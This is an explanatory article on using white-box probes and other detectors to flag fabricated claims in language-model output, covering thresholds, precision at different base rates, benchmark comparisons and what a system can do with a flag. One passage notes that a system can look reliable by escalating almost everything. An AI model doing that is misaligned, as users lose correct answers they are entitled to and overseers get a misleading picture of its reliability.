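# Acting on imperfect internal alarms for fabrication: thresholds, base rates and escalation in deployed language models

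## What is an internal alarm, and what can a system do when it sounds?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false or unsupported things as fact, such as a wrong date or a reference to an article that does not exist. Researchers call this fabrication or hallucination. An internal detector is a classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while it works to score how likely the output is to be a fabrication. It is also called a white-box detector because it needs access to the inside of the model. Black-box methods use only the text, for instance by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. When the internal detector's score passes a chosen threshold, it raises a flag, or alarm. Flags are often wrong, and whoever runs the system has to decide in advance how to respond to them.

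Legal cases show the harm that fabrication can do. In 2023 lawyers at a New York firm used ChatGPT for research in a personal-injury case against the airline Avianca. According to the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge sanctioned two lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material.

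Suppose a model drafts the same filing with a detector attached. The scores stay low through the opening sentences, then jump to 0.85 on the words "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". The system has not looked anything up, so the score is its only evidence of whether the case exists. It could let the citation stand, delete it, print it with a warning, search a case-law database, or hold the draft for a lawyer. The best choice depends on how often citations that score this high are fabricated, and on how much harm a fake case would do compared with a needless interruption.

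### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, used models whose hidden states contain between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. Activations are usually read from the residual stream, which Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes as the running sum that every block of the model writes to. A single number seldom means much by itself, but a classifier can learn a pattern across all of them that tends to differ between sound and fabricated output.

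The commonest internal detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In its linear form, which Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, apply to each token, the whole calculation is

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b, called the bias, shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that total into the score p, which lies between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a score of 0.5. With a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (2, 0.5, 1.5), weights w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −0.5, the dot product is 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Adding the bias gives 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82.

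To set the weights, developers run the model on many questions, store the hidden states, and label each output as fabricated or not by checking it against a reference answer or outside sources. Then they fit w and b so that fabrications score high and correct outputs score low. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, do this for their baseline with ordinary logistic regression, keeping the language model frozen. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simpler method. They average the hidden states behind correct answers and subtract the average for incorrect ones to get w. Their score measures how far a new hidden state lies in the direction of w, which points towards correctness, so a low score is the warning.

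Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for probes that catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and the same reasoning applies to probes for fabrication. But a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, as *Grounding Probes* notes, and no probe contains a list of real court cases. A high score on *Varghese* gives a reason to doubt the citation but cannot supply the right one.

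A system can read the score before the model starts its answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the question. The system can then send the question to a search engine before using any compute on a draft. But the score applies to the whole question, so it cannot be used to identify which name or date in the answer will be wrong. Most chatbots also choose their words with some randomness, so they may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and a score read this early will be the same for both.

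Reading every token lets a probe show where in an answer a possible fabrication occurs. The probes of Obeso and colleagues score each token as it appears, and their system can halt the answer once any token's score passes the threshold. How fast a system can act depends partly on engineering. Khatri's library for running probes on live models has an inline mode, in which the probe can stop the request before the next token but adds its own running time to the response. In the library's asynchronous mode, the probe adds no delay but can only observe. If the interface shows words as the model produces them, the user may already have read half of a false sentence before the probe flags it.

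The last opportunity comes once the answer is complete. *Grounding Probes* has a second "observer" model read the finished response and averages that model's hidden states over all the response's tokens, so the method also works when the activations of the model that wrote the answer are unavailable. The system can then use the whole answer as evidence, and can still withhold it if it made the reader wait instead of displaying the text as it was generated.

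### Counting right and wrong flags

To turn the score into a flag, someone picks a threshold, and the system treats any output that scores above it as suspect. Each output then falls into one of four groups, shown in the table below with hypothetical counts for 200 citations from a model's legal drafts.

| | Fabricated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 171 | 176 |
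| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all outputs that are fabrications, 20 of 200, or 10%. Recall is the share of fabrications that the detector flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged outputs that are fabrications, 15 of 24, or 62.5%.

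Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, since both concern false alarms. In this example, more than a third of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. The two figures have different denominators. The false-positive rate is the nine false alarms divided by all the genuine citations, while precision is the number of correct flags divided by all the flags. If the drafts held ten times as many genuine citations and the same 20 fabrications, precision would fall sharply even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship between precision and the share of citations that are fabricated. Accuracy is even less useful here, because this detector sorts 186 of the 200 citations correctly, or 93%, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

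Silence is not a certificate either. Five of the 176 unflagged citations are fabrications, about 2.8%.

Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers except the base rate. Suppose a lower threshold flags 18 of the 20 fabrications and 36 of the 180 genuine citations. Recall rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%, while precision drops to 18 of 54, or one third. Each pair of recall and false-positive rate is called an operating point, and one detector can have many, depending on where the threshold is set.

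The area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. Pairing each of the 20 fabricated citations with each of the 180 genuine ones gives 3,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the fabricated citation has the higher score, with ties counting half. If the fabricated citation scores higher in 3,240 pairs and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but two detectors with the same AUC can behave quite differently at the one threshold a system uses.

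AUC also does not measure whether the scores can be read as probabilities. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about eight in ten of the citations scoring around 0.8 turn out to be fabrications. The sigmoid keeps scores between 0 and 1 but does not guarantee that they are calibrated. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues omit the sigmoid and do not present their score as a probability. Good ranking is enough for a rule that only needs to put the worst cases first, but a rule that weighs the chance of error against its consequences also needs calibration.

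All of these figures depend on what counts as one output. The table counts each citation separately, but a user receives whole documents. If each genuine citation has an independent 5% chance of being falsely flagged, a brief with ten genuine citations has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. The "fabricated" column also depends on how fabrication is judged. Obeso and colleagues count a name or date as hallucinated if a web search contradicts it or is inconclusive, so some true but obscure details are labeled hallucinated.

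### What a system can do with a flag

The possible responses fall into five groups. They differ in what they use up and in what they keep safe.

| Response | With the *Varghese* citation | What it spends | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged | The citation stands | The safety of a reader who trusts it | Speed, and correct answers that the detector flagged by mistake |
| Abstain | The system withholds the citation or the whole answer | Useful content, including correct content | The reader, from an unsupported statement |
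| Hedge | The citation appears with a mark of doubt | The reader's attention and some trust | The content, and the reader's chance to check it |
| Retrieve or correct | The system searches case law and rewrites the passage | Searches, further model calls and time | The substance of the answer, if good evidence exists |
| Escalate | A stronger model or a lawyer reviews it | Dearer computing or a person's time | Both the reader and the correct answers, if the reviewer has better evidence |

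Error rates can hide the difference between these responses. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of ways to reduce hallucination without retraining, that a correction preserves information and an abstention avoids an unsupported commitment, and that both can raise measured accuracy "under different denominators". If the system deletes all 24 flagged citations from the 200, 176 remain and 2.8% of them are fabricated. If it replaces the 15 flagged fabrications with real cases and keeps the nine real citations flagged by mistake, all 200 remain and 2.5% are fabricated. The error rates are nearly the same, but the first policy loses nine real citations and leaves 15 gaps in the argument.

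A system can respond to an alarm by acting on only part of the answer. In Huang's example, a document states where an event took place but not when. Giving the place and withholding the date tells the user more than a refusal would. If the question rests on a false premise, the correct answer may be to decline and explain why, since a rewrite would only improve the wording of the mistake.

In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe and a threshold together yield a 1 or a 0, and what the system does with a 1 is a separate choice. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of errors in models that reason step by step, usefully separates that choice from the verdict on whether the evidence supports a claim. Harm, reversibility, cost and the share of requests that still get an answer should guide the action but not alter the verdict. High stakes give the system more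 reason to act on its doubt about a citation without making the citation more doubtful. The survey also warns that a cautious system can look reliable simply by escalating almost everything. A detector's test scores therefore cannot establish whether the system around it works. Evaluating the system requires counting the wrong answers it prevents and weighing them against the correct answers lost and the reviewing work created.

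Probes sometimes time out without returning a score, so Khatri's library requires the operator to choose beforehand whether the text should then continue or stop. Khatri suggests continuing for quality monitors and stopping for safety gates, where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer. A probe for invented citations could be a safety gate if the draft is going to a judge, or a quality monitor if it is going into a student's notes.

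## How well do internal detectors spot fabrication?

The best probes that Obeso and colleagues trained catch about 70% of fabrications in long answers full of names, dates and citations, while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct details. Results are less encouraging on short factual questions, where the probabilities a model assigns to its own words sometimes predict errors at least as well as a probe does and take almost no extra computation to collect. Much of the difference probably comes from how each group built its test and which other methods it compared with the probe.

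### Fabricated details in long answers

To get text with many checkable details, Obeso and colleagues took LongFact, a public set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and added roughly ten times as many of their own, including requests for biographies, research summaries with references, and accounts of court cases. Several language models answered the prompts. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which had access to web search, picked out the names, dates, figures and citations in each answer and checked them. With some short trivia answers added, the training set had about 25,000 examples.

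They trained two kinds of probe. One is the linear probe described earlier, placed about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The other is trained together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model, so that the activations become easier to classify.

A name or date usually covers several tokens, so the group used a span-max rule, which gives the whole phrase the highest score of any token in it. In "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong, and averaging over the phrase would lower the score. Training follows the same rule, so one high-scoring token is enough for a fabricated detail, but every token of a correct detail has to score low.

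The comparison methods used only the model's outputs. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity measures how improbable the chosen token was. Semantic entropy takes more computation. For long answers, the system returns to the point just before a detail, samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary. If the continuations give ten different dates, for example, the model is probably guessing.

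The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested.

| Test set | Best output-based method (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) | LoRA probe (AUC) | LoRA recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71, semantic entropy | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65, token entropy | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84, token entropy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
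| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79, semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

At the same 10% false-positive rate on LongFact, semantic entropy catches only 39% of fabrications. The probes did no worse on HealthBench, which is reassuring because the group kept that set out of training. MATH was also new to the probes, and its solutions contain no names or dates to check, so the group scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. The probes still separated right from wrong solutions fairly well, which suggests they respond to something broader than invented names. On three other models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), LoRA probes reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact after training on only 2,000 answers each.

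Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked moderately well on TriviaQA, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89. On long answers, AUCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the model for the task barely helped.

The LoRA probe is more accurate than a linear probe, but unlike a linear probe, it changes the model that is writing the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained with no constraint on these changes cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs restored accuracy to 71.2%, while the probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

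Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for production use, partly because withholding flagged answers in a trial also removed many correct ones.

### How label errors affect the scores

All the long-answer figures depend on Claude's labels, so the group audited those labels. They had a model reword 100 Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors, then ran the labeling system on the result. The system caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and marked 15.8% of the unaltered details as fabricated. Separately, a human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels.

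The labeler, Claude, correctly judged every planted error it singled out, so the errors it missed were ones it never singled out. Training treats any token outside a labeled detail as correct text. The probe is therefore trained to treat missed fabrications as correct, although their tokens carry a tenth of the weight of labeled ones. The test also leaves out missed fabrications, because the group scores only the details Claude singled out. The 72% recall is thus a share of the fabrications Claude found. If both Claude and the probe tend to miss subtle errors, the probe catches a smaller share of all fabrications.

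Genuine details mislabeled as fabricated distort the measurement in another way. Suppose the labeler examines 100 fabricated details and 400 genuine ones, labels all the fabrications correctly, and marks 15.8% of the genuine details, about 63, as fabricated. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 real fabrications, so its measured recall would be 61% (100 of 163).

Label noise can also inflate a detector's score. If Claude tends to label true but obscure details as fabricated, a probe trained on its labels can learn the same error, and the test will count those false alarms as correct detections. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Relabeling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, changed the AUC by only about 0.01, but two models from the same company may well make similar mistakes.

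### Comparisons with the model's own confidence

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reported a result much less favorable to probes in *Detection Without Correction*. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, and compared a probe with the model's confidence. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, adjusted for length. Confidence predicted errors better than the probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUCs were 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. The widest gap in the results table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the abstract gives 0.157. The probe was slightly ahead in the two smallest models, but neither method worked well there.

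A system that already has the answer text and the token probabilities needs to know something slightly different, namely how much the hidden states add to them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this directly. They first trained a combined detector on everything available without internal access: the answer, its format, the prompt, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they added a hidden-state score and recorded the change,

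gain = AUC(outputs + hidden states) − AUC(outputs alone)

One of their tasks resembles the problem of invented citations. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had to recall the catalog number of a security weakness or attack technique, and the researchers counted a response as wrong if it contained a number that wasn't in the catalog. Hidden states raised the AUC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the combined detector also used the full text of the response.

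The gains on catalog numbers were tiny, but for Qwen there was almost no room to improve, because a detector that saw only the number already reached an AUC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data, so that detector could learn that particular ones were fake. This would not help it catch a court case that a model had just invented. A strong probe can add little when the output already contains clear evidence of the error, but in many real cases the output contains much less.

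Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found something similar in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 logical conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already gave 0.887, so the probe's result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears. The model's scores ranked the conclusions quite well, but its cutoff for answering yes was far too low. Moving that cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the yes-no scores.

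When the models had to write the conclusions themselves, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, matched or beat the probes. These models often failed by writing fragments, so the errors were visible in the text. A fluent, correctly formatted citation to a nonexistent case has no such visible flaw, so the finding probably transfers poorly to fabrication. It does show why researchers should compare probes with simple text features before concluding that the probes detect the model's knowledge.

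There is also a general reason to expect limits. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's activations must encode whether it will refuse a question, because the model makes that decision, but may not represent at all whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world. In the paper's tests, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, including the question's category, and that difference was within the noise. If a model has learned a false date as true, a probe may not detect the error.

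At least one small-model result favors hidden states over outputs. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by averaging the difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to just fifty questions. On multiple-choice science questions, this direction gave an AUC of 0.693 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer text. The researchers supplied the candidate answers in that test. When they had models write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to choose among them, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%.

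### Why the results differ

Answer length is probably the most important factor. In a one-line answer, most of the model's uncertainty concerns the fact in question. In a long answer, some of it may also concern how to phrase a sentence or which fact to mention next, and token entropy doesn't separate these. Obeso and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on TriviaQA, ahead of the linear probe's 0.92. On LongFact, entropy's AUC fell to 0.74 and the linear probe's to 0.85. Obeso and colleagues therefore reproduced part of Roy and colleagues' result on short answers, although their LoRA probe still did best there, with 0.97.

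The effect of model size is harder to interpret. In Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe clearly beat entropy on TriviaQA, 0.95 to 0.84, whereas entropy did better in the smaller model. That suggests probes gain an advantage with scale, but Villuri and colleagues found the opposite trend between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on a very different task. Llama-3.3-70B is the largest model in any of these comparisons, and it is about two years older than the leading commercial models of late 2026, so extrapolating either trend to those models would be a guess.

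The probes were also trained very differently. With 500 questions and five-fold cross-validation, Roy and colleagues trained each probe on only about 400 examples. They looked for the signal at just five positions (the end of the prompt and the first four tokens of the response), while their confidence measure used the whole response. More data of the wrong kind would not necessarily have closed the gap. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short answers, the probes stayed about 0.10 AUC behind on long answers, however many examples were used.

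The entropy and perplexity baselines that the probes outperformed had no training, so part of the probes' lead could come from thousands of labeled examples rather than from internal access. For the fairest comparison in the paper, the group used the same labels to train a model to judge its own sentences. That model performed far worse than the probes on long answers, though the group concedes that a better version of this baseline might do better. The group also found that a probe attached to one model can detect fabrications in another model's text, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the answer, rather than only to the model that wrote it.

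The tests also differ. In *Mycelium* (2026), Belikova and Rykov argue that a detection score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are rarely comparable. They ask where a benchmark's errors come from, what kinds of error its labels distinguish, and whether it scores whole answers, claims or stretches of text.

The source of the errors matters because a detector may learn how the researchers produced them. Servedio et al. (2025) made this criticism of earlier work on truthfulness in hidden states, which often used unrealistic synthetic statements instead of the model's own text. LongFact answers come from the models, but each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible. Belikova and Rykov class such data as semi-natural because the errors are real but the conditions make them more common than in ordinary use.

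The choice of questions can greatly affect a probe's score on TriviaQA. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removes the borderline cases, where the model is right only some of the time, and leaves two groups that are easier to separate. Roy and colleagues applied no such filter, so comparing one paper's 0.98 with the other's 0.67 gives very little evidence about which probe is better.

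Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In one example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the unit of annotation and the metric. They also scored each human annotator's markings as if a detector had produced them, using all the text marked by the other annotators as the reference. The average score was 0.07 under a rule that required identical boundaries and 0.75 under one that accepted any marking inside the reference. However, the more lenient rule also gives full marks to a detector that marks only one character of each error.

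The span-max rule is similarly lenient, since one high-scoring token is enough to catch a whole name. It also relies on the labeler to mark where each name begins and ends. A live system doesn't have those labels, so a high score on an ordinary word between two names would also raise a flag. The 10% false-positive rate excludes such flags because it counts only the labeled details.

### What internal access adds when accuracy is equal

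A probe may still be worth having because it takes little computation. Semantic entropy on a long answer with 30 details requires 300 extra continuations, plus calls to another model to compare their meanings. But token probabilities take about as little computation as a probe, so a probe saves computation only over methods that sample repeatedly or call another model.

Probes can also show which words in an answer may be fabricated. Token entropy gives a score for every word too, but it is least accurate on long answers, where locating the error matters most. Asking the model about each sentence can flag a sentence but not the specific words in it, and this method worked poorly on long text.

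A probe's remaining advantage over answer confidence is that it can be used before the model answers. In the four largest models that Roy and colleagues tested, the signal at the end of the prompt had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.66. They suggest that the signal is strongest at this point and fades as the model writes, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the seven models showed a drop with a p-value below 0.05, and neither drop is significant after a Holm correction for seven comparisons, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.007. The smallest was 0.012.

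Villuri and colleagues found that four measures of a problem's difficulty, including prompt length, predicted failure better than any probe that read the model's hidden state before it answered. An early probe score may therefore mostly reflect how hard the question looks. Such a score could be enough to decide whether to run a quick search first, since a needless search does little harm, but it would be a poor reason to refuse to answer.

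## When the alarm sounds, how likely is it to be right?

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on the detector and on the base rate of fabrication in the answers it checks. The same detector's alarms can be right 75% of the time on one set of answers and only 10% of the time on another.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a model produces N details, such as names, dates and citations, and a share π of them are fabrications. Write TPR for the detector's recall (its true-positive rate) and FPR for its false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags π × TPR × N details and wrongly flags (1 − π) × FPR × N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision (PPV), and N cancels out:

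PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a flag is right. The best probe from Obeso and colleagues caught 72% of fabrications in long answers and flagged 10% of correct details. If 50 of 1,000 details are fabrications, it flags 36 of them and 95 of the 950 correct details. That makes 36 of its 131 flags right, a precision of 27%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

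| Base rate | Fabrications flagged, per 1,000 details | Correct details flagged, per 1,000 details | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 216 | 70 | 76% |
| 10% | 72 | 90 | 44% |
| 5% | 36 | 95 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (TPR / FPR)

This probe's likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR, is 0.72 / 0.10 = 7.2. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 7.2 to 19, which is again a probability of 27%. A flag from this probe is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above about 12%.

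The odds form also shows that reducing false positives would improve precision more than raising recall would. Perfect recall would raise the likelihood ratio only from 7.2 to 10, and precision at a 5% base rate from 27% to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% at the current recall would raise the ratio to 72 and precision to 79%. Raising the threshold alone would achieve less, because the detector would also miss more fabrications.

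### Why precision on a test set can mislead

Armstrong and colleagues report a precision of 85.2% for the correctness direction they tested on multiple-choice science questions. That is higher than any figure in the table above, but the detector is much weaker than those in the table. At the threshold that gives this precision, it catches 56.9% of wrong answers and flags 29.7% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by only 1.9.

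The precision is high because three in four answers in the test were wrong, as the paper acknowledges. Nearly every question had one correct option and three wrong ones, and the researchers scored each option as a separate answer, so flagging everything would have given a precision of 75%. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 9%. Both rates are approximate, since the researchers calculated them from bell curves fitted to the scores of one small model.

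Bayes' rule applies in the same way to automated citation checkers, which read only the finished reference and not the model's activations. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested such checkers on 2,526 references, of which 1,036 were genuine records from a computer science database. They made most of the fakes by altering real references, for instance by swapping the authors or changing a word or two of the title, so some fakes cite a real paper with wrong details. Language models invented others, and 108 were found in real documents.

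The group asked twelve language models to judge each reference from memory. It also tested a simple program that checks whether a reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, exists. The table shows results for five of these checkers on the main public portion of the benchmark, where about 54% of references are fake. The precision figures for 5% and 2% base rates come from the group, and those for the benchmark mix follow from the same formula.

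| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 54% fake | Precision at 5% fake | Precision at 2% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 33.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 86% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

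On the benchmark, 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are right. In a more ordinary batch of 1,000 references with 20 fakes, it would flag about 17 of the fakes and 403 genuine references, so only 4.0% of its flags would be right.

The checkers rank in the same order of precision at every base rate because the order depends only on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. The DOI lookup raises the fewest false alarms, but Claude Opus 4.7 has higher precision because it catches four times as many fakes. Precision isn't all that matters, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision in the table but misses more than half of the fakes.

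The assumed 2% base rate may be too high for published papers. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by the company GPTZero, which found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of references that are fake is probably much lower, even if the audit missed many. At a base rate of 0.5%, precision would be 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.0% for GPT-5.1.

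When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database searches per reference, its recall rose to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose, to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and many genuine papers are missing from at least one database.

The group got much better results by running a rule-based program first and having Claude Sonnet 4.6 search only for the references that the program could not settle. This caught 99.0% of fakes and flagged 3.7% of genuine references. The group calls these results an upper bound because it developed the program alongside the benchmark. Even at those rates, if 2% of references were fake, only about 35% of flagged references would be fake.

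### A case where researchers could check the prediction

The low precision figures so far are calculations. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, compared the same kind of calculation with measured results, though in a field far from language models. Their detector scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves and flags them as signs of a major economic announcement. Official calendars show whether an announcement took place. The researchers ran the detector on three sets of dates.

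| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Flags | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation reports) | 10.5% | 596 | 18.3% |

The detector's measured precision on the third set was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% given by Bayes' rule. Someone who had tested it only on the first two sets might have averaged those results and expected 95.5%.

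That prediction used the detector's recall on the third set, which an operator would not know in advance, and a false-positive rate of 36.1%, which the researchers had worked out from the detector's rule. But the result does not depend much on the exact recall. Using the 90% recall from the Federal Reserve dates instead gives a prediction of about 23%, still far closer to the actual figure than 95.5%.

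The Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed the problem, because every date had a real announcement, which made a false alarm impossible. Similarly, a test set made up mostly of fabrications may measure recall well, but it contains too few correct outputs to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and that rate matters most when fabrications are rare. With 100 correct outputs, a detector whose actual false-positive rate is 1% would raise one false alarm on average, but a single test could easily measure a rate of 0% or 3%.

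Combining different sources of data can also hide the problem. Across all three sets of dates, 59% of flags were false, but that average doesn't describe any one set. Suppose 90% of the details a chatbot produces are everyday facts, of which 0.5% are fabrications, and the other 10% are obscure citations, of which 20% are fabrications. With the probe that catches 72% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of true details, overall precision is about 15%. But a flag on a citation is right 64% of the time, and a flag on an everyday fact only about 3.5% of the time. Operators can judge a flag much better if they know what kind of detail it's on than if they rely on the average.

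Correcting for the base rate with Bayes' rule assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but they may not. In HALLMARK, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on references from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data. Obscure citations might likewise cause more false alarms than everyday facts, and then the 64% above would be too high.

### False alarms in long answers

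As in the earlier example of a brief with ten citations, false alarms add up over a long answer. If an answer contains n correct details and the detector falsely flags each with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an alarm wrongly flags 10% of correct details, and these errors are independent, an entirely correct answer with 20 details has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of being flagged at least once. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per detail.

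But false alarms are probably not independent. An unfamiliar topic may raise the scores of every name and date in an answer, so some answers would have many false flags and others none. Suppose the false-positive rate is 2% in answers on familiar topics and 18% in answers on unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct 20-detail answer falls from 88% to about 66%. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either all the details in a correct answer or none of them, the chance is 10%.

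The average number of false flags per answer is two in all of these cases, and dependence changes only how they are spread across answers. When false flags cluster, more correct answers have none, which helps if a single flag causes the system to withhold the whole answer. Clustering helps much less if someone has to check each flagged detail, since the total number of checks stays the same.

Scoring a detector on whole answers rather than individual details can make it look better than it is. Suppose each of an answer's 20 details has an independent 5% chance of being fabricated. About 64% of answers then contain at least one fabrication. The probe flags something in 94% of answers, and 66% of those flagged answers contain a fabrication. That looks far better than the 27% precision for individual details, but the user learns almost nothing from a flag, because 64% of all answers contain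 a fabrication anyway.

### How often models fabricate in real use

The alarm's precision in practice depends on how often current models make things up in ordinary use. Few figures on this have been published, and many come from tests designed to be difficult.

One of these is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI selected to be hard for its earlier models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives SimpleQA hallucination rates of 49% and 52% for two versions of GPT-5. At those rates, the probe with 72% recall and 10% false positives would have a precision of almost 90%.

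Error rates on everyday requests are much lower. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports OpenAI's results for thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, made incorrect claims in about 0.8% of cases, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, the same probe's precision would be about 5.5%.

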